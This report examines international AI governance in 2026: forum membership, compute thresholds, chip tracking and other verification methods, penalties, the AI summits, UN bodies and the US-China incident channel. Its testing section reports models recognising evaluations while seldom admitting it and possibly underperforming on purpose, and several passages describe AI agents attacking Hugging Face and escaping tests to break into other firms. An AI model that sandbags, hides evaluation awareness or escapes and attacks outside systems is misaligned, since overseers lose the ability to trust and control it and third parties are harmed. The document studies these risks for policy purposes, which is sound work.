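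China set out its official position on membership in October 2023, when its foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern the technology, and calls for developing countries to have a greater say. On paper, then, China favours the universal body and rejects the coalition that Amodei proposed.

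China's interests favour the same approach. Any rule against exclusive groups would weaken American chip controls, and China has more support in the General Assembly than at the G7. The new organisation is also less universal than the speech suggested. No Western country and few African ones have signed up, and some experts at the July meeting said it was more about optics than commitment. The training offer comes to about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries.

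Chinese companies have done more for these countries by releasing models that anyone can download. Velland could run one in its own data centre without an audit, and nobody else could switch it off. But Velland would have no forum to tell it whether the model was safe. It also cannot assume that the next model will be free, since Chinese developers have begun to release their models in stages under commercial pressure.

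### A small club or a wide one

For a rough estimate of what a club loses by excluding China, suppose that the danger from AI is proportional to computing power and that every country except China joins. The club's rules would then cover 85% of the danger. If they prevented half of that, they would prevent 42.5% of the total. A body that included China would cover all of the danger, so it could prevent the same amount with rules 85% as effective. On these assumptions, the club is better if including China would weaken the rules by more than 15%, which it easily could.

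But China's share of the danger is probably larger than its share of computing power, because people all over the world can run the models that Chinese labs give away. If Chinese models account for 40% of the danger, the club covers only 60%, and the wider body is better even if its rules are a third less effective.

The calculation also assumes that the club's rules would stay as strict with China outside. They might not, because the members' lead limits how long they can slow down. If Chinese labs are seven months behind, the club could take a six-week delay like Anthropic's and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead during a year's pause. American officials already cite China as a reason to avoid strict rules at home. The club could manage tests and incident reports alone because they take little time, but a long pause would require China's participation.

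Other forums have started small and admitted China later. China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007, 18 years after the G7 founded it, and the Basel Committee in 2009, 34 years after its founding. Both bodies became more useful by expanding, but the original members had already written most of the rules. An AI forum can't wait nearly that long to admit China.

Altman's design ties accepting rules to receiving models, so admitting China would mean giving a rival the technology. A forum could instead separate the two. An open tier, which China could join, would handle common tests, incident reports and bans that nearly everyone accepts, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. A smaller tier would share models and security secrets among countries that trust each other. The Trump administration would still need to accept some kind of global body, and China would need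 to accept permanent exclusion from the smaller tier. China might agree if the United States did not chair the open tier.

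## How could a forum check that its rules are kept?

Suppose the members of a forum agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations until independent experts have accepted its safety case. Each member would then need a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. Otherwise, a country that waited for the experts might learn a year later that its rival had gone ahead without their approval.

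Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that each country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing. Anyone who cheats will do so where the checks are weakest, so even excellent audits of every known data centre would achieve little if nobody looked for secret ones.

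### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could identify the owners of all but roughly a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located the data centres for just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

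The most direct check is to visit a data centre and read the servers' serial numbers, but a determined owner can fake them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment this year of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with dummies bearing the right labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work.

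Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that requires no visit. An agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. If an owner had secretly sold 10% of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time. If it had sold only 1%, the agency would have to request about 300 for a similar chance of finding one missing.

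Software could soon check chips' locations automatically. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They list this among the methods that could be ready in about a year.

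The method can't find a chip that is switched off, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the location check from somewhere else. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported American chips. In a treaty, China would presumably want the same checks on chips that stay in the United States.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

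Inspectors can use a compute threshold to work out which projects to look for. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a single chip would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to reach it. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips.

That many chips would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 chips of the H100 class draw about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 29 megawatts. Nearly all that power turns into heat, and the cooling towers that remove it show up in satellite images. In a test, one program designed to detect data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

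If better training methods cut the computation to a third, the developer could build an equally capable model with about 9,600 chips, which draw just under 10 megawatts. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so that reduction could take a year or less. After three years at the slowest of those rates, about 1,100 chips would be enough, and their cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

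A fixed threshold would stop working in this case. The new run takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is legal, although the model is as dangerous as those the rule's drafters had in mind. The forum could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites among many more candidates. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty.

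Developers can also stay under a threshold by using existing techniques. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model after its initial training, and giving a finished model more computing time to work on each problem. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts only training, so extra computing during use doesn't trigger any duty.

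Even people who want strict limits on AI training disagree about how much computation to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a set number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. A threshold is probably more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for deciding which models are dangerous.

### What the chips are doing

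Inspectors who have counted the chips still don't know what the chips are computing. Electricity records can show the large, steady load of AI training, but a climate simulation can produce a similar load, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Programs that combine power use with other signals have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

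A developer's own records would be better evidence if inspectors could check them. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and list the data used between them. It would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it couldn't alter the copies later without being detected. The inspectors would choose an interval at random, start from the earlier copy and repeat the training. If the result didn't closely match the later copy, the records would be false.

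Inspectors could then add up the computing time. In 100 days, 29,000 chips provide 2.9 million chip-days. If reruns and other checks account for 95% of that, 145,000 chip-days are left unexplained, enough for 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the site can't have broken the rule by itself. But it is five times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A lower threshold therefore requires more exact accounting as well as a wider search.

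### What people can report

A secret project also needs people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the checks that need no new technology. How well these checks work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Labs that hand more of their research to AI agents will need fewer people, so these checks may weaken just as the research becomes more dangerous.

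Resident auditors, like the METR staff now working inside Anthropic, can compare a company's public statements with its internal records and ask engineers what has changed since the last visit, without waiting for somebody to come forward. But they can't report on a project the company hides from them, and a company can end access that it gave voluntarily. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the September release was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. A forum would need its members to require such access by law.

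Incident reports can reveal failures that other checks have missed. In September, Lehane backed requiring companies to notify victims promptly when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and reaches its protected systems or data. But a lack of reports proves very little, because a company may not know about an incident. OpenAI didn't know for some time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

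A forum could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing reports from labs with reports from victims. Suppose labs report 20 incidents, victims report 10, and five appear on both lists. The labs have reported half of the incidents that the victims reported. If they report half of all incidents, the true total is about 40, and nobody has reported 15 of them. The estimate would be rough, because it assumes that the two groups notice incidents independently, which is unlikely to be quite true.

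### The limits of testing a model

Inspectors who test a finished model for safety first need to know that they have the right model, because a lab could submit a safer version than the one it uses or sells. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest confirming that the code and weights in the test match those in deployment or training. This is possible in principle, but today's chips may not be secure enough to prevent a government from faking the match.

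Test results are also much better evidence of danger than of safety. A model that designs a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still be able to, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the second explanation harder to rule out. In 96% of runs of one UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test, an unreleased frontier model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The research behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

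A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a forum would need to know before it could rely on the results.

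Asking a model whether it has recognised a test is not a reliable way to find out. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests might appear harmless until its release. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. They can also examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but this requires much deeper access.

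Even a perfect test before release can come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Lehane says OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. This is a sensible stage for a shared rule too, because a lab may use a model heavily, including to help build the next one, before any customer sees it.

A bad result may be useless once a model's weights are released, because nobody can recall them after thousands of people have downloaded them. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even if a lab never releases a dangerous model, it can't prove that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

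These limits are a reason to require a safety case before training, as Altman proposed at the UN. Inspectors could check some of its factual claims, such as whether monitors cover every copy of the model and whether staff can shut it down. Judging whether those precautions are enough would be harder. Scher and Thiergart think international approval of safety cases might be the better goal. They use compute thresholds in their own analysis because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to establish what a good case would contain.

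### What works today

The table shows what each method could contribute and when a forum could use it.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Who bought new chips | Smuggled and resold chips | Now |
| Timed messages to chips | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips that are switched off | About a year |
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists | Small sites; what the chips compute | Now, above about 10 megawatts |
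| Inspections | Which chips are on a site | Undeclared sites; what the chips compute | Now |
| Reruns of training records | That a declared run took place as described | Undeclared runs elsewhere | Needs research |
| Meters built into chips | How much each chip has computed | Older chips without meters | Several years |
| Model tests | That a model can do something dangerous | Abilities it hides or testers fail to draw out | Now |
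| Safety cases | Why the developer thinks a model is safe | Dangers nobody has thought of | Now, but without an agreed standard |
| Incident reports | That a safeguard failed | Failures that nobody notices or admits | Now |
| Resident auditors | Whether a lab follows its own rules | Projects outside their access | Now, with consent or a law |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Projects with few, loyal staff | Now |

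The methods that are ready now mostly establish where chips are and what people say about them, while the methods that would show exactly what the chips have done are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and similar controls, then another four years to get them into enough data centres. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

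A forum could start sooner by accepting more intrusive checks. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, so inspectors and cameras could carry out some of the checks that chips might later do automatically. This would require more staff. The agency that enforces American chip controls already has too few people and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and accredited private auditors to carry out many of the checks. Those auditors would need protection from the same conflicts of interest that auditors of labs face.

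### Inspecting without giving away secrets

An inspection that reveals more about a violation is also likely to reveal more unrelated information. To rerun part of a training run, an inspector needs the model, the data and the code, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. If a military model is running in the same building, a government may refuse to admit inspectors.

One answer is a small computing cluster that both sides guard and have examined. The inspectors' program would run there on the lab's files, and only the verdict would come out. Confidential computing does something similar in a sealed area of a chip, which runs only code that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Ansari reported in April that this technology did not yet work across many AI chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

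Both approaches leave each side worrying that the other has tampered with the equipment. To avoid this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes through the link between a cluster and the outside world, without using a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could later check the lab's account against that evidence. The method doesn't address undeclared chips.

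Inspectors could also limit what a cluster can do, without looking at its work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to anything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes. It would struggle to join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model. One full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two terabytes.

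New training methods are also lowering this barrier because they exchange updates less often. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but a treaty might have to last for decades.

As a last resort, a country could switch off its chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no electricity. This would reveal almost nothing else, but the chips could do no useful work while they were off. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that enemies will accept intrusive inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both governments already believed that the weapons could destroy them, and American and Chinese leaders would probably have to become much more worried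 about AI before they accepted similar inspections.

### Penalties that would move a lab

Inspectors will often find ambiguous evidence, such as 300 missing chips that the owner says it scrapped. The forum should decide in advance what counts as a violation and who judges it. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself be a violation. Otherwise, a lab that had broken the rules would do better to refuse an inspection than to allow it.

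As in the two-lab game, a penalty has to be large enough to make up for the violations that inspectors miss. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion. If inspectors caught one violation in ten, cheating would cost the lab $150 million on average, which is little to pay for a lead over a rival. If the lab earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a year's ban from that market would cost it $10 billion, or $1 billion on average at the same detection rate. Better inspections would raise both averages without any change in the law.

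Withholding computing power from a lab would hurt it much more than withholding models, which is what Altman's forum would do. Cloud companies already routinely suspend customers' accounts for other reasons. A lab with its own data centres could carry on for a while, but it would fall behind if nobody sold it new chips.

Engineers have also proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence. In one design, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. This would be a very effective penalty, but whoever issued the licences could also disable another country's hospitals or banks if they depended on such chips. Ansari thinks many states would find that unacceptable. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone withheld a licence would help, but nobody has worked out the details.

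Publishing a list of labs that break the rules would cost the forum almost nothing. It would have some effect on labs that sell to banks and hospitals, especially if insurers charged those labs more, and on labs that compete for staff who care about safety. It would have much less effect on a lab that expected customers to forget about the listing once its next model came out.

The strongest penalties come from a lab's own government, which can prosecute executives, seize equipment or stop a training run. The June order took Anthropic's models offline within hours. A forum can therefore best influence a leading lab by getting the lab's government to commit in its own law to acting on the inspectors' findings.

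### Penalties that would move a great power

A forum can't rely on national law when the government itself is the violator. In theory, other countries could cut off even the United States from new chips, since the essential suppliers include companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American technology, so these governments would be very unlikely to try it.

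The United States has already carried out much of this threat against China, but it could still offer to relax its controls as a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that if American officials could verify how exported chips were used, they could drop bans on whole countries and still prevent the uses that worry them. China would gain chips, American companies would gain customers, and China would have a reason to keep admitting inspectors.

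The threat most likely to restrain either country is that its rival will stop complying too. That threat depends on detecting violations quickly. If inspectors discover a secret 100-day training run on day 30, the rival has lost a month and can still demand that the run stop. By day 130, the model exists and nobody can verify its deletion. A quick method of detection that sometimes fails may therefore be more useful than a slow but certain one.

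Barnett argues that a treaty to restrain AI would probably need credible deterrence and, in extreme cases, military force. Barnett thinks leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own labs would probably be worried enough to enforce the treaty. That seems optimistic when the violator has nuclear weapons, because a government could believe that a rival's data centre was dangerous and still decide that bombing it would be worse.

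### What a forum could do without penalties

A forum with no sanctions couldn't stop a country determined to cheat. It could still help countries that would rather comply but don't trust each other, as in the assurance version of the two-lab game. Those countries might benefit more from a shared list of large data centres and early warning of a serious incident than from a fine that nobody would collect.

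The forum could also develop the methods a stricter agreement would need. Members could let each other's engineers try to fool the location checks, or rerun part of an old training run whose details no longer need to be secret. Avellar and Grunewald think that enforcing export controls would provide similar practice. Failures in these trials would be embarrassing, but much less harmful than failures after a treaty took effect.

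The most urgent of these tasks is to start a register of chips. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Until tracking starts, each year's production adds to the number of chips they will have to find.

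## What have governments agreed so far?

No international agreement yet requires any of these checks. Governments have agreed to study AI together, compare ways of testing it and meet regularly. In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. The European Commission is the only international body that can inspect a frontier lab, and its powers cover only the European market. No international body offers its members frontier models in return for following rules, as Altman's forum would.

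The one broad treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which countries began signing in September 2024. It deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national defence, and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

### Four summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also backed a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report is close to the impartial expert analysis that Altman wants from a forum, but its writers depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

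The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a rule. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, for instance when the model could meaningfully help terrorists make a biological weapon. China attended but did not sign. The ministers wanted the proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

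The French hosts had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement, but the United States and the UK refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed a declaration, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations. Its commitments are voluntary and mostly concern spreading the benefits of AI.

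The declarations have gained signatures partly because they require less. The summits have no permanent staff and each host chooses its own agenda, so nobody was responsible for finishing the Seoul thresholds when France had different priorities. This is a good argument for a standing forum, even a weak one, because its staff could keep working on thresholds between summits.

### Institutes that test together

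The governments' testing offices keep working between summits. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes. China has never been a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

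In 2025 the members jointly tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They wanted to learn how a test's set-up affects its result, not to rate the models. A forum would need this work before it could certify anyone, because two institutes that gave the same agent different tools might reach opposite verdicts.

OpenAI's September proposal would build on nearly the same group of countries, adding Germany and India. But the network can't make a lab submit a model. It has no rules for companies, so Anthropic broke none when it released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the British institute.

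### The UN's two bodies and China's organisation

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. Like the IPCC, it is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel has already produced the estimates of American and Chinese computing power cited earlier.

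The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member and met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Its chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments do not have to agree on a text, but they also leave without agreeing to anything. Neither body may deal with military AI.

The United States did not stop the General Assembly from creating the panel, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the 40 members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

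Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, a year before Xi announced its creation. It has a headquarters and a founding agreement, so it looks more like a standing forum than the summits do. But China is its only member with leading AI labs.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does | What Altman's forum would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments the host invites, with companies and experts | Declarations and voluntary pledges | Permanent staff, audits, access to models |
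| Institute network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Joint tests and shared methods | Agreed standards and certificates |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessment of the evidence | Rules based on the assessment |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Yearly discussion | Standards, audits, access to models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, including China | Cooperation and help for developing countries | American members and models |
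| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Exchange of views and warnings of incidents | Other countries, standards, audits |

The platform for democracies that Macron announced at Evian would resemble Altman's forum more closely than any of these do, and it would have the membership Lehane described at the summit. But the other leaders had no way to make the Americans share their models.

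### September at the United Nations

On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, which made an American-backed global regulator very unlikely. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already set out this policy a year earlier, telling the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump also promised in his speech that "we will be very careful", ABC News reported. So he was objecting to foreign control over American AI and to slower growth, and claimed that his own government could handle the risks.

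On the day of Trump's speech, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on international oversight of frontier AI. Joint statements have political weight but no legal force. Such oversight would also need American cooperation to cover most of the leading labs.

France convened the Security Council the next day. According to Stanciuc and Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, this was the first meeting the Council had devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Bengio briefed the Council, and Amodei and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue appeared by video. At a briefing, members listen and make statements but don't vote on a rule.

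The Council has much more power than any body in the table, if it chooses to use it. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to make it illegal to help terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including those that never signed the treaties on these weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as Amodei proposed at the meeting.

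A UN Security Council resolution would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the UK. None of those five would gain from a terrorist obtaining an engineered virus, so a narrow ban might pass. A resolution requiring licences or inspections for frontier labs almost certainly would not pass, because the United States could veto it.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

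The United States and China were negotiating separately in the same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed an incident channel with Chinese officials during trade consultations on the weekend of 19 September. The two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

This was the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, although China's commerce ministry called it their first overall. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed.

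On 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump played down the chance of an AI deal. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next night the White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

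China and the US set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The U.S. and China each published their own version of the AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout.

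A warning system won't work unless both sides mean the same thing by "incident", and neither text defines it. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which events are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

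### How a warning might work

Suppose an American lab's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. The company's engineers see an attack coming from American servers, and Chinese officials have to decide whether the US government ordered it. US officials could call them to explain that a test had gone wrong, list the IP addresses the agent was using and say when the lab expected to shut it down. That might prevent a retaliatory attack.

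But Washington can't explain an incident it doesn't know about, and at first the lab may not know either, as in the Hugging Face case. Even after a lab discovers a critical incident, California's law gives it 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious cyberattack, so Beijing could know about the break-in days before Washington does.

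Beijing would also need a reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The lab's logs would help, but they might reveal how the model broke in. The two sides would do better to agree before an emergency on what evidence an alert should include.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent. Each agreed to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and neither gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A communication channel is least likely to work when relations are bad, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

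Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for firmer terms in early October. It wrote that the November talks should settle which events to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if a country fails to report one. It also wanted a shared definition of a "major risk", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that September's talks had been too short for such details.

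### What came of the November talks

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The official Chinese account mentions no new AI agreement.

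Trump went a little further in interviews, saying that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as wanting "at least minimum guardrails" but adding that "we didn't get into the definition". Until the guardrails are defined, companies have nothing to comply with.

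Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that both sides had promised not to launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the agreement goes beyond a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

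But Xinhua reported Xi's remark about human control without any reference to the military, so the public evidence for a military agreement comes from one side. "Involved" could also mean very little. It could describe an officer who approves 200 AI-chosen targets in an hour, with 18 seconds for each.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue they had scheduled for November. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?") (2026), already looked ahead to the next topic, but its caption still described the meeting as planned for that month. By early December, there was no public sign of an agreed text, a definition of an incident or a working channel. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would give them their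 first shared rule for companies.

### Why Trump rejects global rules but deals with China

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump condemned what he called "globalist regulation" of AI, then met Xi and spoke of working on rules together. These positions conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the September agreement contains no rules. It requires the two governments to talk and to set up a line for warnings, but it places no new restrictions on American labs.

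A bilateral deal also protects the United States from being outvoted. In a global body, American objections might fare much as they did in the 117 to 2 vote on the UN panel. In talks with China alone, the United States can refuse anything it dislikes, and no third country gains a say over OpenAI or Anthropic.

Washington also has more reason to worry about China's mistakes than any other country's, and China is the country most likely to misread an American mistake as an attack. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Countries need such arrangements more with rivals than with friends, and can make them without agreeing about regulation.

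Trump has supported international checks that would apply mainly to things other than AI. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. The system would make up for the convention's lack of inspectors, but it would not police the companies that make AI.

"Minimum guardrails" would be harder to reconcile with Trump's rejection of global rules. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a rule on training that bound both would cover most of the world's frontier development. The result could be close to global regulation, but two governments would have written it, and the other 191 UN members would be affected without having had a vote.

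The administration is also trying to stay ahead of China. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, it announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the American labs' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Competition may not affect a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, but it is much more likely to affect any agreement to slow down, since the country that is behind would be accepting its position and the leader would be giving up part of its advantage.

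China's government has been more supportive of international rules. It called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and Yuyuan Tantian wanted the talks to be open to more countries. Beijing gains from both the bilateral talks, where it meets the United States as an equal, and the UN and its own organisation, where it can speak for countries that the United States has left out. Supporting rules has required little of it so far, because none of these bodies has asked a Chinese lab to stop doing anything.

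### The next meetings

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts and their trade truce. The G20 includes the EU, India, Japan and several other governments that would belong in most versions of an AI forum, but the United States is the host and has made cutting regulation one of its themes. The US and China could realistically agree on which incidents their channel covers, and they wouldn't need the other members' consent.

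Switzerland is to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the UN's Global Dialogue moves to New York the same year. Governments could use either meeting to return to the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The institutes now have more experience of testing, and governments can use July's break-ins as real cases. They could start by asking whether an agent that escapes a test and hacks another company has crossed a threshold, and which government should hear about it first.
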